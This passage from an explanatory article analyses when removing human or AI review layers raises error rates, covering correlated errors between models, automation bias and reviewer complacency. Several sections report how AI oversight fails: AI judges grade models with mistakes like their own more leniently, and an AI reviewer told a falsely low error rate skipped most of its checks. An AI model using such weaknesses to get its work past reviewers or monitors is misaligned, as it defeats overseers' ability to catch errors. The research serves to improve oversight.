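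The machine alone, however, was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where a two-input formula was only slightly better than an average participant. The human layer added errors on balance because two people who jointly overruled the machine were wrong more often than right. This was partly because, in five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the machine's, so a second person's agreement was weaker evidence than the independence assumption implies.

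Berger and colleagues still argue for keeping a person. They point out that people prefer human decision-makers when personal or ethical stakes are high, that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require accountability, and that even advanced AI systems can fail unexpectedly. Only the last reason concerns error rates, and it is serious because a test on 100 images from one collection can't show how a classifier will perform when a hospital buys a new camera. But it is a reason to keep a human who can notice such failures, and the tree guarantees only that one human gave the same answer as the final decision. Also, outside the two skin cancer datasets, the humans in the tests were members of the public recruited online, and experienced professionals might have corrected the machine more often.

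### Do people and AI do better together?

The tree keeps the two judgments separate until the end, but more often a person sees the AI's answer before deciding. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on such combinations, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. It tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

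Generative AI has not removed this shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without outlying experiments, and it rests on only 171 comparisons because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

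An organization that removes its second person and gives the first an AI assistant can therefore expect the first person to improve. These averages don't show that the improvement is large enough to replace a colleague, because most of the experiments compared one person using AI with a similar person working without it, not with two people working one after the other.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, and the person settles any disagreements. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if, in those disagreements, decisions that side with the human are right more than half the time and so are decisions that side with the AI.

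In seven clinical studies, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors alone, and the final decisions fell between the two. In the study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the final decisions 77%. The final decisions were less accurate than the AI because the radiologists usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and they were right in only 202 of those 440 cases. They would have done better to switch to the AI's answer. When they did switch, they were right in 46 of 67 cases.

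In all three successful studies, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern from 2024. The largest gain, from 79% to 88%, came from seven orthopaedists reading twelve X-rays, a sample too small to be strong evidence. It may also matter whether the AI was real or simulated. Researchers simulated the AI's answers in five of the seven studies, and the two that used a real AI system were both among the successes.

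### Which cases should people keep?

People who add errors on average may still remove them in cases that are hard for the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study of this idea, found that an AI rater was right on 87.7% of items, compared with 75.1% for single humans and 80.6% for a three-person majority. On the minority of items where the AI had low confidence, however, its accuracy was 60.5% and the humans' was 71.3%. In the study, sending only those items to people produced higher accuracy than using the AI alone.

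Later attempts have mostly failed to repeat this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone (69.3% against 68.9%). People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) then looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They chose 3,957 items on which both people and AI often erred, and collected judgments from 416 people. The AI was right on 65.3% of items and three-person human committees on 62.5%. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even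 when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. None of the rules reliably identified the items on which the humans should have been believed over the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how often people judge a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that it is true. If the AI puts the probability at 95%, and its estimates are accurate, then following it gives the right answer 95% of the time. An organization should automate that case if people who see the estimate are right less than 95% of the time, and give it to a person if they are right more often. In a fact-checking experiment with members of the public, people did worse than the AI where it was confident, because they put too much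 weight on their own judgment, but they improved accuracy where it was unsure. The best design automated the confident cases and left the rest to people. It beat full automation, and showing people the AI's estimate in the remaining cases made almost no difference.

That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best design for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the new model's estimates and the earlier measurements of people. The best design still gave people a substantial share of cases, though much smaller than before, but it was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts more generally that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually do better than the person it assists. How soon that happens depends on how much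 information the person has that the AI lacks. Members of the public checking facts have little such information, but a doctor who has examined the patient, or an engineer who knows why a colleague wrote the old code, may have a good deal.

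## What changes when reviewers make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that reviewers err independently, but real reviewers often make the same mistakes. When both reviewers miss the same bad proposals, the second catches fewer than calculated, so removing that reviewer does less harm. When both wrongly reject the same good proposals, removing the second reviewer also saves fewer of them. Shared mistakes can therefore make removal more or less attractive, depending on which overlap is larger.

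### The removal rule with correlated votes

Let r_B be the correlation between two reviewers' votes among bad proposals, and r_G the correlation among good ones. A value of 0 means that they vote independently and a value of 1 that they always vote alike. If the reviewers are equally skilled, both approve a bad proposal with probability

b² + r_B · b(1 − b),

and both approve a good one with probability

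g² + r_G · g(1 − g).

These formulas only rearrange the definition of correlation. When r_B is 0, the pair accepts a fraction b² of the bad proposals, as before. When r_B is 1, it accepts a fraction b, the same as a single reviewer.

Removing a serial reviewer therefore adds (1 − r_B) · b(1 − b) to the false acceptance rate and takes (1 − r_G) · g(1 − g) off the false rejection rate. It lowers the expected loss exactly when

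κ(1 − r_B) · b(1 − b) < (1 − r_G) · g(1 − g).

When both correlations are zero, this is the rule for independent reviewers. The inequality reverses for parallel review, as it did in the independent case. The table uses the same reviewers as before, with g = 0.8 and b = 0.25.

| Arrangement | r_B | r_G | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Removal lowers the loss if κ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
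| Two serial reviewers | 0 | 0 | 36% | 6.25% | 0.85 |
| Two serial reviewers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Two serial reviewers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 32.8% | 17.5% | 1.71 |
| Two serial reviewers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 26.4% | 10% | 0.43 |
| One reviewer | – | – | 20% | 25% | – |

If the two correlations are equal, they cancel out of the inequality, so the better choice stays the same, but removing a reviewer makes less difference. At a correlation of 0.5, dropping the second reviewer changes each error rate half as much as it would if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. In the example of 1,000 proposals, 300 of them bad, where a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, removal adds 85 units of harm instead of 169 and still saves 635 readings. The organization comes out ahead once a reading costs more than about 0.13 units, down from 0.27. Shared mistakes therefore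 strengthen the case for cutting a reviewer to save money.

Unequal correlations can reverse the decision about whether to keep a second reviewer. With r_B = 0.6 and r_G = 0.2, the reviewers mostly overlook the same bad proposals but reject different good ones, so the second reviewer catches few additional bad proposals and still blocks many good ones. Suppose a false acceptance does three times as much harm as a false rejection, which makes κ about 1.3. The second reviewer would be worth keeping if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but with these correlations the errors do 387 units of harm with two reviewers and 365 with one.

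Correlation between reviewers' mistakes can help in serial review. When κ is below the break-even, one reviewer is better than two, and correlation makes two reviewers behave more like one. But in a majority vote, shared mistakes usually increase both kinds of error. Li and Hai proved this for small correlations when g is above one half and b is below it. They also found no case in which a common correlation lowered the total loss across 2,700 combinations of settings.

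If the reviewers differ in skill, their separate error rates leave a wide range for the joint one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers accept bad proposals with probabilities b₁ and b₂, both accept one with probability

b₁b₂ + r_B · √[b₁(1 − b₁) · b₂(1 − b₂)].

If one reviewer accepts 10% of bad proposals and another accepts 5%, then 0.5% of bad proposals get past both when their mistakes are independent. That rate rises to 5% if the first reviewer also accepts every bad proposal the second one accepts. An organization that has only tested the reviewers separately could therefore misjudge their combined error rate by a factor of ten.

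### Vote correlation and latent correlation

Many studies of AI reviewers report a different number, the latent correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden scores that reviewers compare with their cut-offs. Each score combines a part common to all reviewers with a part specific to that reviewer, and the latent correlation is the common part's share of the score's variance. Votes correlate less than the scores behind them because a vote records only which side of the cut-off a score fell on.

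If reviewers approve 80% of good proposals (g = 0.8) and 25% of bad ones (b = 0.25), a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a vote correlation of about 0.37 among good proposals and 0.38 among bad ones. A pair of these reviewers accepts 13.5% of bad proposals. Using 0.6 as the vote correlation in the joint approval formula would overstate that rate as 17.5%.

The opposite mistake, using the vote correlation in a standard formula that needs the latent correlation, can cause a much larger error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found an average vote correlation of 0.53 and a latent correlation of 0.78 in the same answers. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems. The formula predicts 2.1% with the latent correlation, which is already too low, and only 0.16% with the vote correlation.

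In four tasks that resemble review, Li and Hai had models approve or reject factual claims, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Half of the mathematical solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs had a small change that made them fail a test. Twenty open-weight models from ten families and eight commercial models judged every item four times, producing 174,384 votes.

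The latent correlation between open-weight models of different families averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Because these averages are nearly equal, the decision whether to remove a review layer would, on average, be about the same as if the reviewers made mistakes independently. Particular pairs could differ a good deal, though. On the factual claims and misconceptions, some of the most similar pairs overlapped more on bad items than on good ones.

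Repeated answers from one model, sampled with some randomness, had a median latent correlation of 1.00. A majority vote over three answers from the same model lowered the expected loss by only 0.001 on average. A company that counts three runs of one model as three approvals therefore has, in practice, one reviewer.

### What a very large committee cannot fix

Correlated reviewers don't approach perfection as a majority committee grows, as independent ones do, because adding members averages out only the part of the score that each reviewer has alone. Li and Hai give the error rate that remains in an infinitely large majority committee. If each member is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, it is

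Φ(−z(p) / √ρ),

where z is the same function as before and Φ reverses it, turning a position on the bell curve back into a probability.

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate after unlimited reviewing is Φ(−z(p)/√ρ) = Φ(−0.842/0.775), or about 14%. A single reviewer errs 20% of the time, so unlimited reviewing removes less than a third of the errors. Between 21% and 90% of the single reviewer's errors would remain over most of the range of correlations (0.24 to 0.85) that Li and Hai found between open-weight families.

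The formula describes identical reviewers with one common source of error, but the actual votes followed a similar pattern. On three of the tasks, enlarging a committee from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.07, from starting values between 0.25 and 0.53. On the mathematics task, the loss rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

Changing the number of required approvals helped more. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose an approval threshold for each committee, and tested the thresholds on the other half, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing thresholds that accounted for the loss from each type of error, while assuming that the models' errors were independent, reduced the average to 52.50. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. Over four-fifths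 of the improvement came from accounting for the losses from the two types of error, which an organization can do without measuring any correlation.

Correlation also changes how to read a unanimous vote. Li and Hai describe a nine-member committee in which each member approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and members' votes are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Nine approvals can then be weaker evidence of quality than eight, because unanimity may mean that all nine members made the same mistake.

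### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

A simple formula converts a panel of k similar reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) examines lasting biases that evaluators share, such as a preference for a certain kind of candidate. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their day-to-day inconsistencies still average out, falling to 29% of one person's. The panel's scores are therefore steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased, and their steadiness can easily be mistaken for accuracy.

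*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to AI judges, with ρ as the correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

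Results from other recent panels are similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is worth few independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

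Parallel review also loses some of its advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the language models, about 20% received none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't a false rejection rate, but it shows how little a second or tenth application may help if every firm's software marks applicants down for the same things.

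The approval rates of two reviewers and the correlations between their votes determine how often both approve. Chen points out that these figures aren't enough for three or more reviewers. For example, if three reviewers each err half the time and no two reviewers' errors are correlated, all three might err together in none of the cases, an eighth of them, or a quarter. An organization with a larger AI panel therefore has to count directly how often all its reviewers are wrong on the same case.

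### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. These results show that the models make many of the same mistakes, but the percentages aren't correlations between reviewers' votes, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject has only one way to be wrong.

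In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the stronger bands. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the overlap is probably not just a result of stronger models failing mainly on hard questions.

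Measurements on 2026 models are consistent with the trend, though none tests it as systematically. Among the commercial models in Li and Hai's study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the latent correlation on bad items averaged 0.78 for misconceptions and 0.90 for factual claims, compared with about 0.60 for open-weight models of different families. The commercial averages are based on only ten and three pairs of models, respectively, because the estimate fails when a model approves or rejects nearly everything. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel fell to the equivalent of 1.93 independent judges, which implies that the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44.

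Letting models reason before they vote has had mixed effects. It lowered the correlation among open-weight models in Li and Hai's data but made no clear difference among commercial ones. In Kohli's test, it raised the correlation to 0.46.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which may hide some shared failures. Chen gave a large group of models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong, compared with none when the options were given.

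Stronger reviewers can let fewer bad proposals through even when their votes are more correlated. Two reviewers with b = 0.25 and a vote correlation of 0.38 jointly accept about 13% of bad proposals, while two with b = 0.10 and a correlation of 0.7 accept about 7%. However, the second reviewer in the stronger pair removes only about a quarter of the first one's false acceptances, compared with almost half in the weaker pair. As models improve, an additional AI reviewer may therefore contribute less even while the organization's error rate falls.

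There is only weak evidence that choosing a second AI from a different company reduces shared mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear difference after accounting for ability and task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear difference when 15 models estimated unknown quantities, and the models erred in the same direction on the same questions.

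Gorbett and colleagues show why making two models' errors less correlated may achieve little. They used simple classifiers to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In their formula, much of the joint error comes from the product of the two models' individual error rates (b₁b₂), which doesn't depend on correlation. A buyer choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its maker.

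### When an AI reviews an AI's work

Error rates measured on ordinary proposals can be misleading when an AI wrote the proposals. Suppose an AI author checks its own drafts and submits only those it would approve. The bad proposals that reach the reviewer are then precisely those whose faults the author overlooked. If author and reviewer have the same b, the reviewer approves a share of them equal to

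b + r_B(1 − b).

With b = 0.25 and a vote correlation of 0.38, the reviewer approves 53% of the bad proposals it receives, more than twice the rate on an unselected pool. At a correlation of 1, roughly what we would expect if a model reviewed its own work, the reviewer approves all of them. A company that tests its AI reviewer on planted bugs or human mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate how many of its coding AI's mistakes the reviewer will catch.

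Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges are lenient toward models like themselves. Nine models graded other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

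Kim and colleagues found a matching pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer as the model supplying the key, because shared wrong answers counted as right. But a reviewer needn't rely on the answer it would have given, and checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one. A model may detect a fault in a finished program that it would have introduced if it had written the program. The formula above is therefore more useful as a caution about tests on unselected work than as a prediction for any particular system.

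Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that models from rival companies resemble each other because they learn from much of the same internet text, are trained further on similar human feedback, and have similar internal designs. Spiro compared the forecasts of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions about future events. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. The study didn't separate the three causes. Goel and colleagues studied models with a different internal design and concluded that changing the design alone may not make mistakes more diverse.

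### People err alike too

Human reviewers aren't independent either, so for an organization deciding whom to replace, the relevant comparison is between the pairs of reviewers it could actually have. Berger and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more than with the machine in five of six datasets, but the size of the gap varied widely. On their scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the gap ranged from 0.09 for deepfake videos to 0.70 for one set of forecasts. In the sixth dataset, on predicting rearrest, people agreed with the machine slightly more than with each other. The study measured agreement over all cases together, so its figures can't be used to estimate r_B and r_G separately.

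Other evidence suggests that people make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel. The method favours the humans, however, because it treats the answer given by most of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not be counted as an error. Spiro cites earlier work that put the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, far below the 0.77 for the three models.

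These findings are compatible, because people may be less alike than AI models are and still be more like each other than like an AI. If so, the effect of replacing a human reviewer with an AI depends on whether the other reviewer is human. Replacing one of two similar humans can make the pair more independent, but replacing the last human leaves two AI reviewers, which often fail together.

The next table shows an organization at both steps. The humans have g = 0.8 and b = 0.25, and their votes correlate at 0.5. The AIs are the more lenient reviewers from the earlier swap example, with g = 0.9 and b = 0.35. As before, 300 of 1,000 proposals are bad.

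| Two reviewers in series | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Cost, if a false acceptance costs 5 and a false rejection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar humans (vote correlation 0.5) | 196 | 47 | 430 |
| One human and one AI, independent | 196 | 26 | 327 |
| Two AIs, if they were independent | 133 | 37 | 317 |
| Two AIs with a latent correlation of 0.6 | 113 | 64 | 433 |

Replacing one human with this lenient AI raised false acceptances when the humans were independent. Here it cuts them by almost half without adding false rejections, because the replaced human caught few bad proposals that the other had missed. The human-AI pair accepts fewer bad proposals than the two humans did as long as the correlation between the AI's votes and the remaining human's stays below about one third. Berger and colleagues reach a similar result for the hybrid confirmation tree in simulations.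 If people's judgments are highly correlated with each other but not with the machine's, the tree can beat a majority vote of three people even when the machine is less accurate than a person.

If the two AIs have a latent correlation of 0.6, a typical value for models from different families, replacing the second human more than doubles the false acceptances and cancels the benefit of the first replacement. The result would probably be worse if an AI also wrote the proposals. Assuming that the two AIs are independent makes the second replacement look like a further small gain. Even with the correlation, a more accurate AI could justify the second replacement. A lower κ could too, because the two AIs reject far fewer good proposals than the human and AI together.

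The second row of the table also depends on the human judging each proposal before seeing the AI's verdict, because a person who sees the verdict first may adopt the AI's mistakes.

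## Do the remaining human reviewers check as carefully as before?

In the screening formulas, g and b are fixed, but how carefully people check depends on what they see and who else is checking. A reviewer may defer to an AI's advice, become less vigilant when errors are rare, try less hard because a colleague will also check, or lose skill while an AI does part of the work. Removing a layer can therefore do more or less harm than the formulas predict, depending partly on which layer is removed.

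### Seeing the AI's answer first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. To see how it affects review, suppose an AI and a human review in series, and the human sees the AI's vote first. In a fraction d of cases the human copies the AI's vote, and in the rest the human judges independently. If the AI approves bad proposals with probability b₁ and the human's own judgment would approve them with probability b₂, both approve one with probability

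b₁ × [d + (1 − d) × b₂].

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, this becomes b² + d · b(1 − b), which is the earlier formula for correlated reviewers with d in place of r_B. Copying the AI half the time therefore has the same effect as a vote correlation of 0.5, even if the human's own judgments would have been independent of the AI's.

The table adds deference to the earlier comparison, with the same humans, lenient AI and 1,000 proposals. Its first two rows are unchanged.

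| Arrangement | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Cost, if a false acceptance costs 5 and a false rejection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar humans (vote correlation 0.5) | 196 | 47 | 430 |
| AI and human, judging independently | 196 | 26 | 327 |
| AI first, human copies it half the time | 133 | 66 | 461 |
| AI first, human always copies it | 70 | 105 | 595 |

Replacing one of the two humans with an AI lowers the cost from 430 to 327 if the remaining human never copies the AI, but raises it to 461 if they copy it half the time. Deference therefore makes it riskier to replace a human colleague with an AI whose answer is visible. It also means that removing the remaining human and relying on the AI alone adds 134 units of cost instead of 268.

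An organization can prevent reviewers from copying the AI's verdict by having them record their own before they see it. But the AI then can't flag something they would overlook, such as a faint mark on a scan, until after they have judged.

People sometimes get worse answers with AI than without it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyses an experiment that gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants were right 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60.0% with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with AI finished faster. They may have trusted the model too much, but Lijo points out that even people who knew its weaknesses might have checked little if a wrong answer had few consequences for them.

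### How radiologists treat an AI's opinion

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a second reviewer responds to an AI. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists, marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases. They could accept, dismiss or add to the first reader's marks, and they made the final decision. The researchers randomized whether each case had an AI or human first reader, and whether they told the second reader which it was.

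| | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone: cancers found | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader alone: healthy breasts cleared | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| First reader alone: accuracy | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| Final decision: cancers found | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final decision: healthy breasts cleared | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final decision: accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first than when a colleague did, although the second readers were better at correcting the AI. After controlling for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI first, mostly because the radiologists dismissed its false alarms.

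Both findings can hold because the AI made many more mistakes before the second reading. Suppose, with rounded numbers, that an AI makes 26 errors in 100 readings and the second reader corrects half of them, leaving 13. A human makes 15 errors and the second reader corrects a third, leaving 10. The odds of correction are twice as high for the AI's errors (one to one, compared with one to two), but more of its errors remain. In the study, the second reading added 6.8 percentage points to the AI's accuracy and 0.5 to the humans', so it narrowed the initial gap of 10.5 points but didn't close it. The AI's lower starting accuracy depended partly on its threshold, which the researchers had set so that it found about as many cancers as the human first readers.

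Knowing who had read first raised second readers' correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These rates appear to be shares of all readings, not just mistaken ones, because second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors (48%) over the whole study. They had all received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, so they had reasons to doubt it. Their doubt also led them to dismiss 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the AI.

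This is evidence that experts don't simply copy a machine, but the two readings were still far from independent. Second readers were right 95% of the time when the first reader was right and 48% of the time when the first reader was wrong. The study's counts give a correlation between the two readers' votes of about 0.61 for breasts with cancer and 0.53 for healthy ones. Both readers missed the cancer in 32 of 368 readings, compared with about 6 expected from independent readers with the same miss rates. Some of these shared misses would have occurred anyway, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. The study had no group of second readers who judged without seeing the first opinion, so we can't tell how many of the shared misses resulted from seeing it.

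### When errors become rare

More than a third of the women in that study had cancer, compared with about six in a thousand in ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may have made the radiologists more alert than usual. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes a similar complacency among guards at nuclear sites, who almost never face an attack.

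Checking less when errors are rare can also be a sensible decision. Lijo models a worker who receives a draft from an AI and decides how long to check it. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/s), where s is the average time needed to find an error. Finding an error costs r minutes of repair, and missing one costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error, q, is above a threshold

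q* = s / (c − r),

and the best checking time is then s × ln(q/q*). If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed (b) | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
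| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

In the model, as the share of AI drafts containing an error falls from 30% to 2%, the reviewer saves time but sends out just as many errors. Quality improves only once the AI is so accurate that its drafts aren't worth checking. The share of errors the reviewer misses, b, therefore depends on how many drafts contain one. A reviewer who misses 2.8% of errors in a test where 30% of drafts contain one would miss 42% in a job where only 2% do, and both levels of checking would be sensible.

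This makes removing an earlier layer look better. In the first serial example, removing the first reviewer raises the share of bad proposals that reach the second from 12% to 30%. The second reviewer then has reason to check for longer and to apply the stricter standard that suits a lone reviewer. But this happens only if they know about the change. A reviewer who still expects 12% will check for as long as before, so b stays the same and the original formula applies.

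Underestimating the error rate can do more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall because of the extra missed errors. A worker who believes errors are ten times as common as they are loses only about 7 minutes, as long as some checking is worthwhile.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the true value of any of them. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of briefs had an error,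 it checked nothing in about three-quarters of them. At 10% and above, it checked every figure. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although the model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. The experiment involved one AI model with its costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence of how people check. It suggests that an organization can weaken an AI review layer just by telling the reviewer that the work it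 receives is usually good.

### When someone else will also check

A reviewer may also make less effort when others are reviewing the same work, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in which participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. When participants thought nobody else could hear, 85% tried to help, but only 31% did when they thought four others could.

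After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons. The first is common-mode error, which includes mistakes that reviewers share. The second is social shirking, where guards rely on each other. The third is overcompensation, where an organization that feels safer takes more risks.

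Bunn restates Sagan's numerical example of shirking. A lone guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, four stop 76% and six stop none. The result depends heavily on how shirking is modeled. If each additional guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the share of attacks stopped peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the share rises to almost 100%. Bunn also notes that more guards might make each one braver, because some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no chance of stopping. No public data showed which assumption was right, and Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out.

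Sagan's lone guard resembles a reviewer who approves 25% of bad proposals (b = 0.25). If adding a second reviewer makes both less careful, so that each approves 40% of bad proposals, the pair accepts 16% of them instead of the 6.25% that the formula predicts. Removing one reviewer then raises false acceptances by 9 percentage points, about half the predicted increase of 18.75. An organization that measured b while both reviewers were working could overestimate the increase even more. It would find b = 0.4 and expect removal to raise false acceptances from 16% to 40%, but the remaining reviewer would become more careful and accept only 25%. This happens only if the remaining reviewer knows nobody else is checking and has enough time to do more.

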